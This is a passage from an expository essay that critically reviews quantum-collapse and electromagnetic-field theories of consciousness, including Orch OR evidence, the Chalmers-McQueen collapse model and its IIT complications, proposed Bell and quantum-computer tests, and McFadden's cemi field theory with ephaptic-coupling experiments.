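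Experiments on tryptophan in microtubules suggest that quantum effects can occur in warm proteins, which sceptics of Orch OR sometimes seem to doubt. But the energy travels only about 6.6 nanometres, less than the length of one tubulin, and lasts only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Orch OR needs a superposition that spans thousands of neurons and displaces enough mass to collapse, and superradiance requires neither. Tryptophan also needs about 4.4 electronvolts to reach the state in which it emits light, or 160 times the typical thermal energy. The experimenters supplied this energy with ultraviolet light, but a neuron in the dark would need another source.

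It also isn't clear how the light would affect firing. Khan and colleagues cite experiments in which Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group recorded rapid vibrations in the microtubules of cultured neurons and found that the vibrations matched the neurons' firing better than membrane voltage did. The group also reports that electromagnetic waves at the microtubules' natural frequencies change the voltage between neighbouring cells. If other laboratories confirmed this, it would help Orch OR explain how tubulin affects the cell membrane. But vibrations don't have to be quantum to affect a neuron, and Ma and Wang say independent researchers still need to show that the effect is real and that it is quantum.

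### Quantum signals in a brain scanner

In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez claimed to have found signs of quantum processing in conscious people. A magnetic resonance scanner detects the spins of hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. Kerskens and López-Pérez used a sequence of magnetic pulses designed to suppress the usual signals, and still saw small bursts of signal in time with the heartbeat. They argued that the bursts came from entangled nuclei, and that anything in the brain that could entangle nuclei must itself be quantum.

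The signals were related to scores on short-term memory tests and weakened when participants fell asleep. Kerskens and López-Pérez concluded that the quantum process was probably important for consciousness and thought.

A critic replied that movements of the brain and blood with each heartbeat could produce similar signals, and that small changes to the pulse sequence could create or remove them. Kerskens and López-Pérez answered that they had controlled for this. Khan and colleagues say the critic offered no classical alternative, but Ma and Wang describe several candidates, including blood flow and magnetic forces between distant molecules. Physicists know that those forces can produce this kind of signal in ordinary liquids.

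By April 2026 nobody had published an independent replication, so even the existence of the quantum effect is in doubt. The experiment also didn't test whether the effect changes neural firing. The link with sleep doesn't settle the matter, because heart rate and blood flow change during sleep too. Ma and Wang recommend running the same sequence on lifeless test objects and on people under deep anaesthesia, with several laboratories using the same analysis.

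## Proposals that consciousness itself changes quantum outcomes

Orch OR and Fisher's theory need fragile quantum states to survive inside neurons. Other theories avoid this requirement by giving consciousness a direct role in collapse. In some, consciousness causes superpositions to collapse, whereas in Orch OR collapse produces consciousness. In others, consciousness changes the probabilities of the outcomes.

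### Wigner and Stapp

In 1961 Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who looks for a flash of light and either sees it or doesn't. If the source of the flash is in a superposition, the Schrödinger equation puts the friend in a superposition of having seen it and not having seen it. Wigner found this absurd, because the friend would be "in a state of suspended animation" until someone asked what he had seen. He concluded that the superposition collapses when the friend becomes conscious of the result. *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios* (2025) describes this as the mind directly affecting matter, and notes that physicists have not generally accepted the idea.

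Wigner also thought that nobody could state the laws of quantum mechanics consistently without mentioning consciousness. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) points out that Bohmian mechanics is a consistent formulation that doesn't mention consciousness and in which the wave function never collapses. Quantum theory therefore allows a role for consciousness but doesn't require one.

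Henry Stapp gave the mind a larger role, in which it determines what is measured, such as a particle's position or its spin. He calls this "asking a question of nature", and the answer is random, with the standard probabilities. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, note that Stapp treats the asking as a basic process that nothing else explains. Stapp thinks that when people concentrate on raising an arm, they ask in rapid succession whether the brain is still in the state for raising it, and that this holds the brain in that state long enough for the arm to move.

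The idea relies on the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement stops a system from changing. Suppose that a system left alone would turn smoothly from state A into state B in one second:

state after t seconds = cos(90° × t)·A + sin(90° × t)·B

A check after a tenth of a second finds the system in A with probability cos²(9°), or about 98%, and that result returns it fully to A. With ten checks during the second, the chance that every check finds the system in A is 78%. With a thousand checks, it is 99.8%.

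This works because the chance of a change grows with the square of the time since the last check, so halving the interval divides the chance by four. But once decoherence has removed the interference between A and B, the chance grows in proportion to the time. Halving the interval then only halves the chance per check, so checking twice as often makes no difference. Stapp says his theory assumes strong decoherence. To keep a neuron's state from changing, however, the mind would have to probe it faster than it decoheres, and Tegmark estimated that a neuron that is both firing and not firing decoheres in 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

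### Consciousness that resists superposition

Chalmers and McQueen have developed the most detailed version of the idea that consciousness causes collapse. Chalmers once dismissed attempts to link consciousness and quantum mechanics. According to *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, he attributed them to a "Law of Minimization of Mystery", the hope that two mysteries have a common source. He and McQueen still don't endorse the collapse idea, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation.

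Some philosophers take seriously the idea that consciousness collapses the quantum wave function, partly because two standard objections to it weaken each other. Many physicists reject the idea because it seems to require dualism. Many philosophers reject dualism because they think physics is causally closed, which would leave a non-physical mind nothing to do. But if collapse is real and physical theory doesn't specify what triggers it, a non-physical mind may have a role. The idea is also compatible with physicalism, since the trigger could be a complicated physical property that is identical to consciousness.

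Chalmers and McQueen assume that each total state of consciousness, meaning everything a person experiences at a given moment, goes with a particular kind of brain state. They then add a law that consciousness resists superposition. For an electron in a superposition of two places, a and b, the result is as follows:

1. The electron interacts with a detector, which enters a superposition of showing a and showing b.
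2. Someone looks at the detector. The superposition spreads to the eye and then to the early stages of the visual system.
3. It reaches the brain activity that goes with experience, so the person starts to enter a superposition of seeing a and seeing b.
4. Because consciousness resists this, the brain collapses to one of the two, with the standard probabilities. The detector and the electron are entangled with the brain, so they become definite as well.

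On this view, a detector that isn't conscious could remain in a superposition until something conscious interacted with it.

### Why the resistance can't be absolute

The simplest version of the law would forbid superpositions of conscious states altogether. Mathematically, this is the same as continuously measuring which conscious state the brain is in, and the quantum Zeno effect then prevents that state from changing. For example, the Schrödinger equation can take a brain from dreamless sleep to waking only through superpositions of the two. As the number of measurements grows without limit, the chance of ever waking falls to zero. For the same reason, a universe that began without consciousness could never acquire any.

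Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of experience but make them unstable. They adapt continuous spontaneous localization, a theory in which superpositions collapse gradually under random noise. The physicist Philip Pearle, who developed that theory, compares the process to gambling. Two players start with $60 and $40 and toss a coin for a dollar at a time until one of them has everything. The first player wins 60% of the time. Similarly, if a brain is in a superposition of seeing red, with probability 60%, and seeing blue, with probability 40%, the two probabilities drift at random until one reaches 100%. The brain ends up seeing red in 60% of cases.

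In the simplest version, the interference between experiences i and k fades at the rate

(λ/2) × (aᵢ − aₖ)²

where λ sets the overall speed and the law assigns a number, a, to each experience. Superpositions of very different experiences collapse quickly, and superpositions of similar ones last longer.

This version allows consciousness to begin. In the early universe, a few of the superposed alternatives would eventually contain conscious creatures. Nearly every collapse would leave a universe without consciousness, but eventually one would leave a universe with it. The speed of collapse, λ, has to be low enough to allow this and high enough that nobody's experience stays superposed for long. Chalmers and McQueen have not shown that any value of λ meets both conditions.

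### The costs of gradual collapse

One problem is that people must sometimes be in superpositions of experience, which Wigner found absurd. A person in such a state would report seeing one thing or the other, unlike someone with double vision, who reports seeing two things. They might have both experiences without having them together, or some unfamiliar combination of the two, and in either case they could not notice or describe it. Chalmers and McQueen consider these superpositions a significant drawback.

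The law also has to specify how different any two experiences are. For this, the proposal uses integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. IIT measures how far a system's present state constrains its past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. The result, called Φ (phi), is supposed to be the amount of consciousness in the system.

Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, make collapse depend on the amount of consciousness, measured by Φ. Chalmers and McQueen object that the amount alone isn't enough. Suppose someone in a dark room watches a screen that is in a superposition of green and blue. We have no reason to think seeing green involves more consciousness than seeing blue. If Φ is the same for both, the superposition doesn't collapse.

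In *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, Kent (2020) replies that the two values of Φ would almost never be exactly equal in a real brain, because green and blue excite different cells and evoke different memories. A tiny difference in Φ might be enough, just as a tiny difference in gravity is enough in Penrose's theory. Engineers might build a network that could have two different experiences with exactly equal Φ, but a network in a superposition of them might have no experience at all. Kent's reply makes the simpler model defensible for human beings. It doesn't address another objection from Chalmers and McQueen, that in this model only the amount of consciousness would have any effect, not its content (green or blue).

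Chalmers and McQueen's model uses IIT's full description of the structure of an experience. In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023, revised March 2026), McQueen, Durham and Müller found that this makes the model's law extremely complicated. They studied a "dyad", two units that swap states at every step. It has four possible states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the version of IIT that Chalmers and McQueen used, all four have the same Φ but correspond to different experiences. Two experiences are fairly similar if their states differ in one unit, and very different if their states differ in both.

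A single number per experience cannot capture these similarities and differences. If 00 is at zero on a line, 01 and 10 must be on opposite sides of it, because they are equally close to 00 but far from each other. 11 is just as close to both of them, so it must also be at zero. The law then treats 00 and 11 as the same experience, although they are supposed to be very different.

The solution is to give each experience many numbers, with a separate collapse term in the law for each. For n units with d states each, the law may need

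(2ⁿ − 1) × (2dⁿ + 1)

terms. That is 27 for the dyad and 385 for three units with three states each. For ten units that are simply on or off, it is more than two million. McQueen and colleagues think something similar will happen in any theory where an experience depends on how a brain is wired as well as on which neurons are active. They don't claim that this refutes the model, but it does remove much of the appeal of having a precise one, because nobody could calculate what it predicts for a brain.

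### A link written into the law

Chalmers and McQueen answer the coupling question with two laws. The first specifies which experiences go with which brain states, and under the second, experiences resist superposition. Together, the laws let neurons and consciousness affect each other.

These proposals avoid some of the worst problems of other theories. Consciousness doesn't have to push an ion channel harder than thermal noise does. The superposition already contains one alternative in which the neurons for "red" are firing and another in which the neurons for "blue" are, and collapse leaves only one of them. The alternatives don't have to interfere with each other either, so it doesn't matter if they decohered long before the collapse. Energy is still a constraint, because collapse tends to heat matter slightly and so can't be too frequent or too violent.

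But the model assumes the link that other theories try to explain. It needs a separate theory of consciousness to explain why activity in one part of the brain triggers collapse and activity in another doesn't. The law would also be unlike any known law of physics. The Core Theory describes how fields affect one another at a point, whereas this law would depend on the organisation of billions of cells. If IIT is right, the law would even depend on what those cells would have done in situations that never arose. In Carroll and Parola's terms, consciousness would switch on the filter function σ.

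Every basic law assumes something. Newton's law of gravity assumed that masses attract each other without explaining why, but physicists accepted it because one short formula accounted for falling apples, the tides and the orbits of the planets. The proposed law of collapse may need millions of terms, and so far no observation requires it.

A further problem for the dualist version is that if each experience always goes with the same kind of brain state, the brain state could trigger the collapse by itself. Chalmers and McQueen accept that no experiment could distinguish this from collapse triggered by consciousness. They think a dualist should still prefer consciousness as the trigger, because a basic law should involve basic properties and because people ordinarily believe that consciousness has effects.

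### Collapse with fair dice

If consciousness causes collapse with the standard probabilities, it affects when a choice becomes definite but doesn't make any option more likely. Suppose a million people are choosing between tea and coffee, each with a brain in a superposition that gives tea a 60% probability. About 600,000 of them will ask for tea, whether consciousness, gravity or some unconscious property of the brain causes the collapse.

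Consciousness therefore doesn't make people any more likely to run from a tiger, solve a problem or say "I am conscious". An ordinary computer with a random number generator could reproduce the same patterns of behaviour. Chalmers and McQueen accept most of this and call the remaining role "dice-rolling". They reply that consciousness still causes the behaviour, even if the mathematics would be the same without it. On their view, when a superposition collapses to an experience of red, the experience leads the person to say that they are experiencing red.

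This partly answers the report question, because the person's words depend on which experience occurs. But the brain was already wired to produce the word "red" in one alternative and "blue" in the other, and collapse did not create that wiring. Unbiased random outcomes don't help James's argument either, since natural selection can favour an effect of experience only if that effect makes useful behaviour more likely.

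Chalmers and McQueen mention a way to give consciousness a larger role, though they don't find it attractive. Perception might obey the standard probabilities, while the experience of making a choice favours intelligent actions. But if a person's wishes could make "up" more likely for one of a pair of entangled particles, someone measuring the other particle light years away would see the proportions change, and the two people could send messages faster than light. A theory that altered the probabilities would have to rule out such messages or allow them.

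### Loading the dice

Carroll's formula, p(a) = f(ψ_a, M_a), allows the probability of an outcome to depend on a mental variable, M_a. In Chalmers and McQueen's main model, a special case of this formula, M_a has no effect and the probability is the usual |ψ_a|². Kent suggests that M_a slightly changes the probability, through a weight that depends on the experiences.

A small bias would be very hard to detect. Suppose two outcomes would normally be equally likely, but the experience that goes with one of them gives it a weight of 1.001. Its probability rises from 50% to 50.025%. This difference would equal one standard deviation of chance variation only after about four million trials. Most experiments couldn't detect it with any number of trials, because, as Carroll points out, such a rule might change chemical reactions in a brain without affecting equipment that isn't conscious.

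Kent's weight applies to the whole history of the universe rather than to individual events. He illustrates this kind of law with ten numbered balls, divided equally between two urns. At each of 20 steps, someone picks a ball at random and moves it to the other urn. Normally, the number in the first urn fluctuates around five. Kent then adds a rule that makes a whole sequence of moves more probable the closer that number stays to a steady decline from five to zero. The first urn will usually end up nearly empty, although no particular move has to break the ordinary rules.

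If histories that contain more experience get more weight, the effect of this weighting on a mutation today would depend on how much experience the creature's descendants will ever have and how they will affect other conscious life. To the creatures, the future would seem to influence the past. Kent offers this only as a simplified example to show that such laws are logically possible.

This law also includes the link to neurons, but that isn't enough to make it useful. The physical patterns that produce experience must also happen to help brains process information. Otherwise the law could favor creatures for activity that did nothing for them. Kent calls this a big assumption. His law would increase the amount of experience in the world, and the assumption connects that experience with seeing, remembering and deciding.

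Carroll doubts that collapse is an especially good place for the mind to act. He compares it to the pineal gland, the part of the brain where Descartes thought the soul met the body. Someone who wants mental properties to change chemical reactions could just as well alter the Schrödinger equation. Physicists already disagree about collapse, which makes it look more inviting, but the standard probabilities have passed every test so far.

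### Tests with quantum computers

If a system shows interference between two states, it has not yet collapsed to one of them. In 2019 physicists observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. This rules out theories in which every particle is conscious and superpositions of experience collapse quickly. A panpsychist who thinks consciousness causes collapse has to say that the collapse is very slow in simple systems.

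According to the older version of integrated information theory (IIT), even a system of two elements is slightly conscious, so a small quantum computer could test Chalmers and McQueen's model. In 2016 researchers built a quantum Fredkin gate, which can be in a superposition of swapping two bits and leaving them alone, and the superposition survived. This doesn't count against the model, because IIT normally requires feedback and information apparently passes through the gate in only one direction. Chalmers and McQueen suggested using trapped ions to add feedback.

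McQueen and colleagues propose a simpler device. Two photons travel through optical cables that cross without touching and feed back into each other, and each photon's polarisation represents 0 or 1. The researchers report no experiment, and the result of one would be difficult to interpret. If the units are the photons, IIT gives the pair no joint consciousness, because the photons never affect each other. The device counts as a conscious dyad only if its units are places in the cables. In the newest version of IIT, the dyad has the same experience in all four of its states, so there would be no superposition of experiences to collapse.

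Chalmers and McQueen say it would be "foolhardy to bet against" larger and larger superpositions in quantum computers. If these appear, a supporter could say that collapse is slow or requires a higher value of Φ. Each result would still narrow the options by pushing the threshold for collapse closer to the complexity of a brain.

Neven, Read and Rees (2021), in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, propose a different use for a quantum computer. Neven, who works at Google Quantum AI, and his coauthors think that pleasant feelings go with useful behaviour because a conscious system can choose pleasant states over unpleasant ones. Their machine would have these parts:

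- a quantum circuit that prepares a state they argue the machine might experience as pleasant
- an error-correcting loop that protects this state from disturbance
- a system that translates measurements of the state into English words for feelings
- a neural network whose mistakes threaten the pleasant state

They conjecture that it would learn better than a machine without the protective loop. Kent describes their work as a serious proposal to look for deviations from quantum theory.

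Neven and colleagues argue that physics leaves room for such choices because a computer with 100 quantum bits has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible outcomes. At a million measurements a second, it would take at least 4 × 10¹⁶ years to see them all. Being unable to check every probability doesn't mean that quantum theory gets them wrong. A bias strong enough to improve the machine's behaviour should also show up in something much easier to measure, such as how often it classifies pictures correctly. Even if the machine learned faster, that might be because the loop gave it an extra training signal.

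### Tests with conscious observers

In the most direct test of Chalmers and McQueen's model, experimenters would put a person in a superposition of two experiences and look for interference. If they found none, and nothing else could have destroyed the interference, this would suggest that people cause collapse. But they would have to isolate the person from every stray molecule and photon, and Chalmers and McQueen call the idea far-fetched. Chalmers and McQueen think it may be more feasible to simulate a brain on a quantum computer, although the simulation might lack whatever causes collapse in living tissue. Kent suggests interference experiments with viruses and eventually bacteria, but he sees no clear reason to expect either to be conscious.

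He also proposes a version of a Bell experiment. In these experiments, physicists measure pairs of entangled particles at two places and choose between different measurements at each. If each particle carried its own instructions and nothing travelled faster than light, a certain combination of the correlations between results could not exceed 2. Quantum theory allows up to about 2.83, and experiments agree with quantum theory.

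Kent noticed that this evidence has a gap if collapse happens only when someone becomes aware of a result, and if its effects travel no faster than light. In the experiments so far, instruments recorded the results and people looked at them later, when a signal would have had plenty of time to pass between the two sides. To close the gap, a person at each end would have to choose a measurement and see the result before light could travel from one to the other. If this took half a second, they would have to be at least 150,000 kilometres apart. That is about twelve times the width of the Earth, so at least one of them would have to be in space, for example on the Moon.

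In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent still lists this experiment as a proposal, along with the search for anomalies in quantum computers. He gives a credence of 0.15 to new laws that would make an effective "consciousness meter" possible.

In an easier kind of Bell experiment, human choices decide what the detectors measure. The physicist Lucien Hardy worked out a detailed plan for one, to test whether free decisions escape the laws that govern everything else. He strongly expected the usual result, but thought a surprise would be important enough to justify the experiment. In 2016 the BIG Bell Test collaboration used choices from about 100,000 volunteers playing an online game, and the results agreed with quantum theory. The volunteers only supplied the choices, and instruments recorded the outcomes, so the experiments did not test whether collapse happens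 only when someone looks.

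## Electromagnetic fields as the seat of consciousness

Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness hold that a person's experience is the brain's electromagnetic field, or some part of it, and that neurons matter for experience because they produce this field. If consciousness changed quantum outcomes, physics would need a law that nobody has observed, but field theories don't require such a law. Physicists have understood electric and magnetic fields since the nineteenth century, and doctors routinely record the brain's field with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

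The main attraction of field theories is that they might explain the unity of experience, the same problem that led Pearce to quantum theory. In *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field*, McFadden (2020) starts with a computer that recognises photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. By the time its last step produces her name, its first steps may already be working on the next photograph, so it never holds all the information together at one moment. McFadden thinks chains of neurons have the same limitation. In a field, the influences of many sources combine at every point in space. Gravity at the Earth's surface, for example, combines the pulls of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. He concludes that only a field could hold a unified experience, and he calls his theory the conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory.

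But the combined field at any point doesn't preserve the separate pieces of information that went into it. If two neurons contribute 2 and 3 units to the field at some point, the total is 5, the same as if they had contributed 1 and 4. McFadden compares the field to a Wi-Fi signal, which a phone can pick up anywhere in a room. The phone can recover the message because the signal changes extremely fast and the phone has circuits designed to decode it. The brain's field as a whole contains plenty of information, but different parts of that information are in different places, as with neurons.

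The psychologist Leo Poom also argues that separate neurons can't produce a unified experience. In *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* (2026), he suggests that slow, widespread rhythms in the field provide the sense of a surrounding space, and that faster, local patterns provide the objects and colours in it. He admits that most field theories don't yet specify which patterns are conscious.

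Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, tries to specify the shape of conscious fields. The philosophy of mind blog Conscious Entities, in *Archive for December, 2012* (2012), summarises the proposed shape as four layers: negative charge on top, then a positive region, a neutral one and another positive one. In Pockett's theory, the conscious field has no influence on behaviour. McFadden (2023), in *Consciousness*, treats whether the field influences behaviour as the main division among field theories, and in his own theory it does. Pockett's theory doesn't explain why people's words match their experiences, so only theories like McFadden's can answer the report question.

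### How neurons make the field

When ions flow into one part of a neuron, current has to leave through another part to complete the circuit. The fluid outside becomes slightly negative where ions enter and slightly positive where current leaves, so the neuron acts like a tiny battery. The voltage at any point in the tissue is roughly

φ = (1/4πσ) × (I₁/r₁ + I₂/r₂ + I₃/r₃ + …)

where each I is the current leaving one patch of membrane, r is the distance to that patch and σ is how well the tissue conducts. The electric field is how steeply this voltage changes from place to place, in volts per metre.

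McFadden estimates that one neuron's field extends only about 80 micrometres, a region containing at most about 200 neurons. A stronger field needs many neurons that lie in the same direction and are active together. If 10,000 such neurons act in step, they produce 10,000 times the field of one, but if they act at random times, they typically produce only 100 times (√10,000) because most of their contributions cancel.

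In the cerebral cortex, large neurons called pyramidal cells stand side by side, so their fields add up. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has such tight folds that neighbouring fields tend to cancel. McFadden thinks this explains why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness.

Synchronized firing was one of the original reasons for the theory. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers found that neurons in an animal's visual system fired in step when the animal attended to something. McFadden argues that a field theory predicts this, whereas theories based on neurons give no reason to expect it. However, synchrony helps neurons signal to each other regardless of the field, because signals that arrive together are more likely to push the next neuron over its threshold. McFadden replies that unconscious processing should need synchrony just as much for this purpose.

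Poom points out that the brain's currents change too slowly for their field to radiate as radio waves. At 40 cycles a second, an electromagnetic wave has a wavelength of 7,500 kilometres in empty space, so within a head the field follows the currents with practically no delay.

### How the field acts on neurons

A pyramidal cell is long, and when it lies along an electric field, a little current enters at one end and leaves at the other. This brings one end slightly closer to the firing threshold and moves the other slightly further away. *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation* reports that a steady field of 1 volt per metre shifts the voltage at the cell body by about 0.2 millivolts.

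If opening an ion channel moves 12 elementary charges, a voltage shift of 0.2 millivolts changes the energy of opening by 0.0024 electronvolts. That multiplies the odds of opening by at most 1.09, so it would take about 500 independent readings to raise the signal to one standard deviation above chance. The shift is roughly fifty times the thermal noise in a cortical neuron's voltage.

The brain's own fields are strong enough to have such effects. During a rhythm called theta, the field in the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, reaches about 4 volts per metre. This would shift a cell's voltage by 0.8 millivolts, at 0.2 millivolts for each volt per metre.

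Neurons produce the field, and the field changes the chance that their ion channels open. No other theory of this kind answers the coupling question as concretely.

### Experiments on brain slices

In 1942 Angelique Arvanitaki found that activity in one squid nerve fibre could affect an adjacent one, and coined the word "ephaptic" for such effects. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, blame a 1951 experiment for the decades of neglect that followed. Karl Lashley and colleagues put strips of gold foil and gold pins into the visual cortex of monkeys to short-circuit any currents there. The monkeys' vision seemed unaffected, so Lashley concluded that such currents were not important.

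Supporters of field theories think he was wrong. MacIver (2022), in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, argues that researchers misinterpreted the early experiments, because the field fills the whole tissue and metal near the surface disturbs only part of it. Poom adds that the monkeys might have used their eyes without being conscious of what they saw, as some people with brain damage do. That is possible, but it would mean ordinary visual behaviour doesn't need the conscious field.

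Most of the modern evidence comes from slices of brain kept alive in a dish. In 2010 Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick studied slices of ferret cortex that alternated between activity and silence. According to *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, steady fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre sped up this rhythm by shortening the silent periods, and alternating fields synchronised the rhythm with their own oscillations.

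Fröhlich and McCormick also replayed fields that they had recorded in living brains. *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* reports that this made the slices' rhythm much stronger. In another test, electronics measured the slice's activity and immediately applied a field based on it, to imitate how a natural field affects the neurons that produce it.

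These slices still had working synapses, which could amplify a small effect. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied fields to rodent cortex without synaptic activity. *The Spectro-Contextual Encoding and Retrieval Theory of Episodic Memory* describes how the fields still influenced when single neurons fired and coordinated the firing of groups, particularly when the fields alternated fewer than eight times a second. Such weak local fields can change the timing of spikes without changing their number.

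An applied field might behave differently from a natural one, so *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* used the slow rhythm of one piece of cortex as the source of the field. It reports that this natural field affects the rhythm of neighbouring tissue.

In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues cut slices of hippocampus and found that slow waves could cross a gap of up to 400 micrometres, where neither chemical nor electrical synapses could carry them. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* describes a later test in six slices, in which experimenters used a laser to start waves on one side of a complete cut and detected them on the other, at frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles a second.

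The waves travelled at 0.10 to 0.13 metres a second, fast enough to cross 400 micrometres in about four milliseconds. A small molecule would take over a minute to diffuse that far, so chemicals leaking across the gap can't explain the result.

But this speed makes it hard for such waves to explain the unity of experience, because at 0.1 metres a second, a wave would take a second and a half to cross a human brain. The field itself spreads almost instantly, so the delay presumably comes from neurons responding before the wave moves on.

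### Evidence from living animals

*Neuronal effects of epicranial current stimulation in macaque cortex* (2025) extends the work on applied fields to living monkeys. When electrodes spread the current widely, stronger fields made neurons fire more closely in step with the current, at both 10 and 40 cycles a second. With a more focused current, which produced weaker fields at the recording sites, field strength had no such effect overall.

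Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller studied the brain's natural field during memory tasks. McFadden reports that the neurons involved in holding a particular memory varied from trial to trial, while the electric field stayed more stable. He thinks this is because the memory is in the field. But the field reflects the combined activity of many neurons, and an average is often more stable than the things it averages. The mean of a thousand dice rolls hardly changes from one set to the next, even though it has no influence on the individual rolls. Hunt and MacIver cite further work by Pinotsis and Miller as evidence that the field helps to form memory networks. That work relied on models fitted to recordings, so it is less direct than an experiment that changes the field.

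Animals have specialised ephaptic connections in a few places. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* describes one in the cerebellum, where a cap-shaped structure keeps the current from one kind of neuron close to another kind. A voltage of only about 0.2 millivolts outside the second neuron changes its firing rate. In fruit flies, Poom reports, neighbouring taste neurons inhibit each other ephaptically, so sweetness can suppress bitterness.

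These are good examples of useful coupling, but they offer little support for a field theory of consciousness. McFadden himself considers the cerebellum unconscious, and the flies' taste neurons influence one another over a very short distance. A field can evidently help neurons process information without producing a unified experience.

### Are the effects large enough?

The 0.2-millivolt shift from a field of 1 volt per metre is about as large as the random fluctuations of 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts that a pyramidal cell produces by itself. It is much smaller than the fluctuations caused by synaptic input in a living brain. A resting neuron is about 15 millivolts below its threshold, so a shift this small will rarely determine whether it fires.

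Supporters give two answers. One is that many neurons in an active brain are already close to threshold. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* explains that, in McFadden's view, such neurons are especially common when a person is undecided, so the field has most influence when someone is making a choice. The other is that the field pushes many neurons in the same direction at once. If background signals make each neuron's voltage fluctuate by 3 millivolts, averaging over 225 neurons reduces the fluctuations to 0.2 millivolts, the size of the field's effect. This assumes that the neurons fluctuate independently. Neighbouring neurons usually share some inputs, so the number of neurons needed would be higher.

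The field's main influence is probably on timing. *The goo that binds us* (2026) cites models in which fields of 1 to 5 volts per metre shift a spike by one to three milliseconds. That could matter wherever the brain uses precise timing. *Network Desynchronization with Sine Waves* (2025) tested alternating fields of 0.3 to 8 volts per metre on cortical slices and found effects ranging from synchrony to desynchrony, depending on the field's strength and frequency.

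Poom also thinks ephaptic coupling explains the varying firing thresholds that Hameroff attributes to microtubules. Ephaptic coupling may contribute, but McCormick explains similar variation without it.

A more serious concern is that the evidence is strongest for brain states in which people are usually unconscious. The slow rhythm in the cortical slices resembles the one in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. It is also the largest synchronised rhythm in the brain, so its fields are unusually strong. During ordinary wakefulness, the cortex's fields are generally weaker and change faster, and researchers know less about their effects.

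McFadden answers a similar objection about epileptic seizures, which can produce very strong fields in unconscious people. He says a highly regular field contains little information, so it can't encode a thought. That is reasonable, but it means a conscious field must be complex as well as strong enough to affect neurons. He gives no measure of how complex it must be.

### Does the field add anything to the charges?

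In the formula, φ depends only on currents and distances, so these determine the field. Hunt and MacIver agree that charges and currents determine its pattern. The field therefore can't contain any information about the brain that isn't already in the charges and currents. It usually contains less, because many different patterns of current could produce the same field.

McFadden uses the fact that different firing patterns can produce the same EEG to support his theory. EEG is a good guide to whether someone is conscious. If consciousness depended on particular firing patterns, he argues, unconscious patterns would sometimes produce the same EEG as conscious ones and disrupt this correlation. But even if such patterns are physically possible, brains may not produce them often. EEG mainly detects large groups of neurons acting together, and several neuron-based theories also link consciousness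 to coordinated activity on that scale, so they could explain the correlation too.

He also cites an experiment in which monkeys reported whether they could see a target. Early in the visual system, the firing of neurons didn't depend on whether the monkeys saw it, but slow changes in the local electric field did. This could be evidence that the field matters more than the firing, but much of the field comes from currents at synapses, so the changes may only mean that signals were arriving from other parts of the brain.

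A field theorist can correctly say that the field is real and has effects of its own, even though charges determine it, since charges influence each other only through fields. But this is true of everything neurons do. A resting neuron has a voltage of 70 millivolts across a membrane about 5 nanometres thick, which is a field of 14 million volts per metre. This field holds the ion channels closed, and textbook accounts of the spike include it.

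McFadden describes his view as a dualism of matter and energy, in which ordinary neuroscience locates consciousness in matter and he locates it in the energy of the field. This description is misleading because ordinary neuroscience already includes electric fields. His theory differs in claiming that the much weaker field spread through the tissue produces experience. He needs the argument about unity to support that claim, since the physics gives no reason to prefer the weaker field.

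### Scanners and power lines

If experience is an electromagnetic field, people might expect it to change whenever they walk under a power line or lie in a brain scanner. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* gives one standard answer, which is that the fluid in the brain conducts electricity well and keeps outside fields from affecting it. For a slowly alternating electric field and a head treated as a ball of tissue,

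field inside ≈ 3ε₀ω/σ × field outside

where ε₀ is the standard constant for electric forces and ω is 2π times the frequency. Under a large power line, the field outside might be 10,000 volts per metre, alternating 50 times a second. The field inside would then be only about 0.0003 volts per metre. A standing body concentrates the field, but even a hundredfold increase would leave it far below the brain's own.

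| Electric field | Volts per metre |
|---|---|
| Across a resting neuron's membrane | 14,000,000 |
| In the cortex during a pulse of magnetic stimulation | about 100 |
| Between neurons, from the brain's own activity | 1 to 10 |
| Weakest field in Fröhlich and McCormick's slice experiments | 0.5 |
| Inside the head under a large power line | 0.0003 to 0.03 |

This answer works for electric fields, but magnetic fields pass through the head. A hospital scanner typically produces a steady magnetic field of 1.5 or 3 tesla. A steady field doesn't drive currents in a head that stays still, so it hardly affects neurons. The scanner's smaller coils create electric fields when they switch on and off, but those fields reverse about a thousand times a second, and a neuron's membrane responds only weakly to changes that fast. McFadden adds that such fields don't have the structure of a thought, so at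 most they could disrupt thinking.

All this explains why scanners don't disturb neurons, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because in these theories experience is the field itself. The brain's own magnetic field is about 10⁻¹³ tesla just outside the head. In a 3-tesla scanner, the total field is about thirty trillion times as strong as that, yet people in scanners have ordinary experiences, apart from occasional dizziness.

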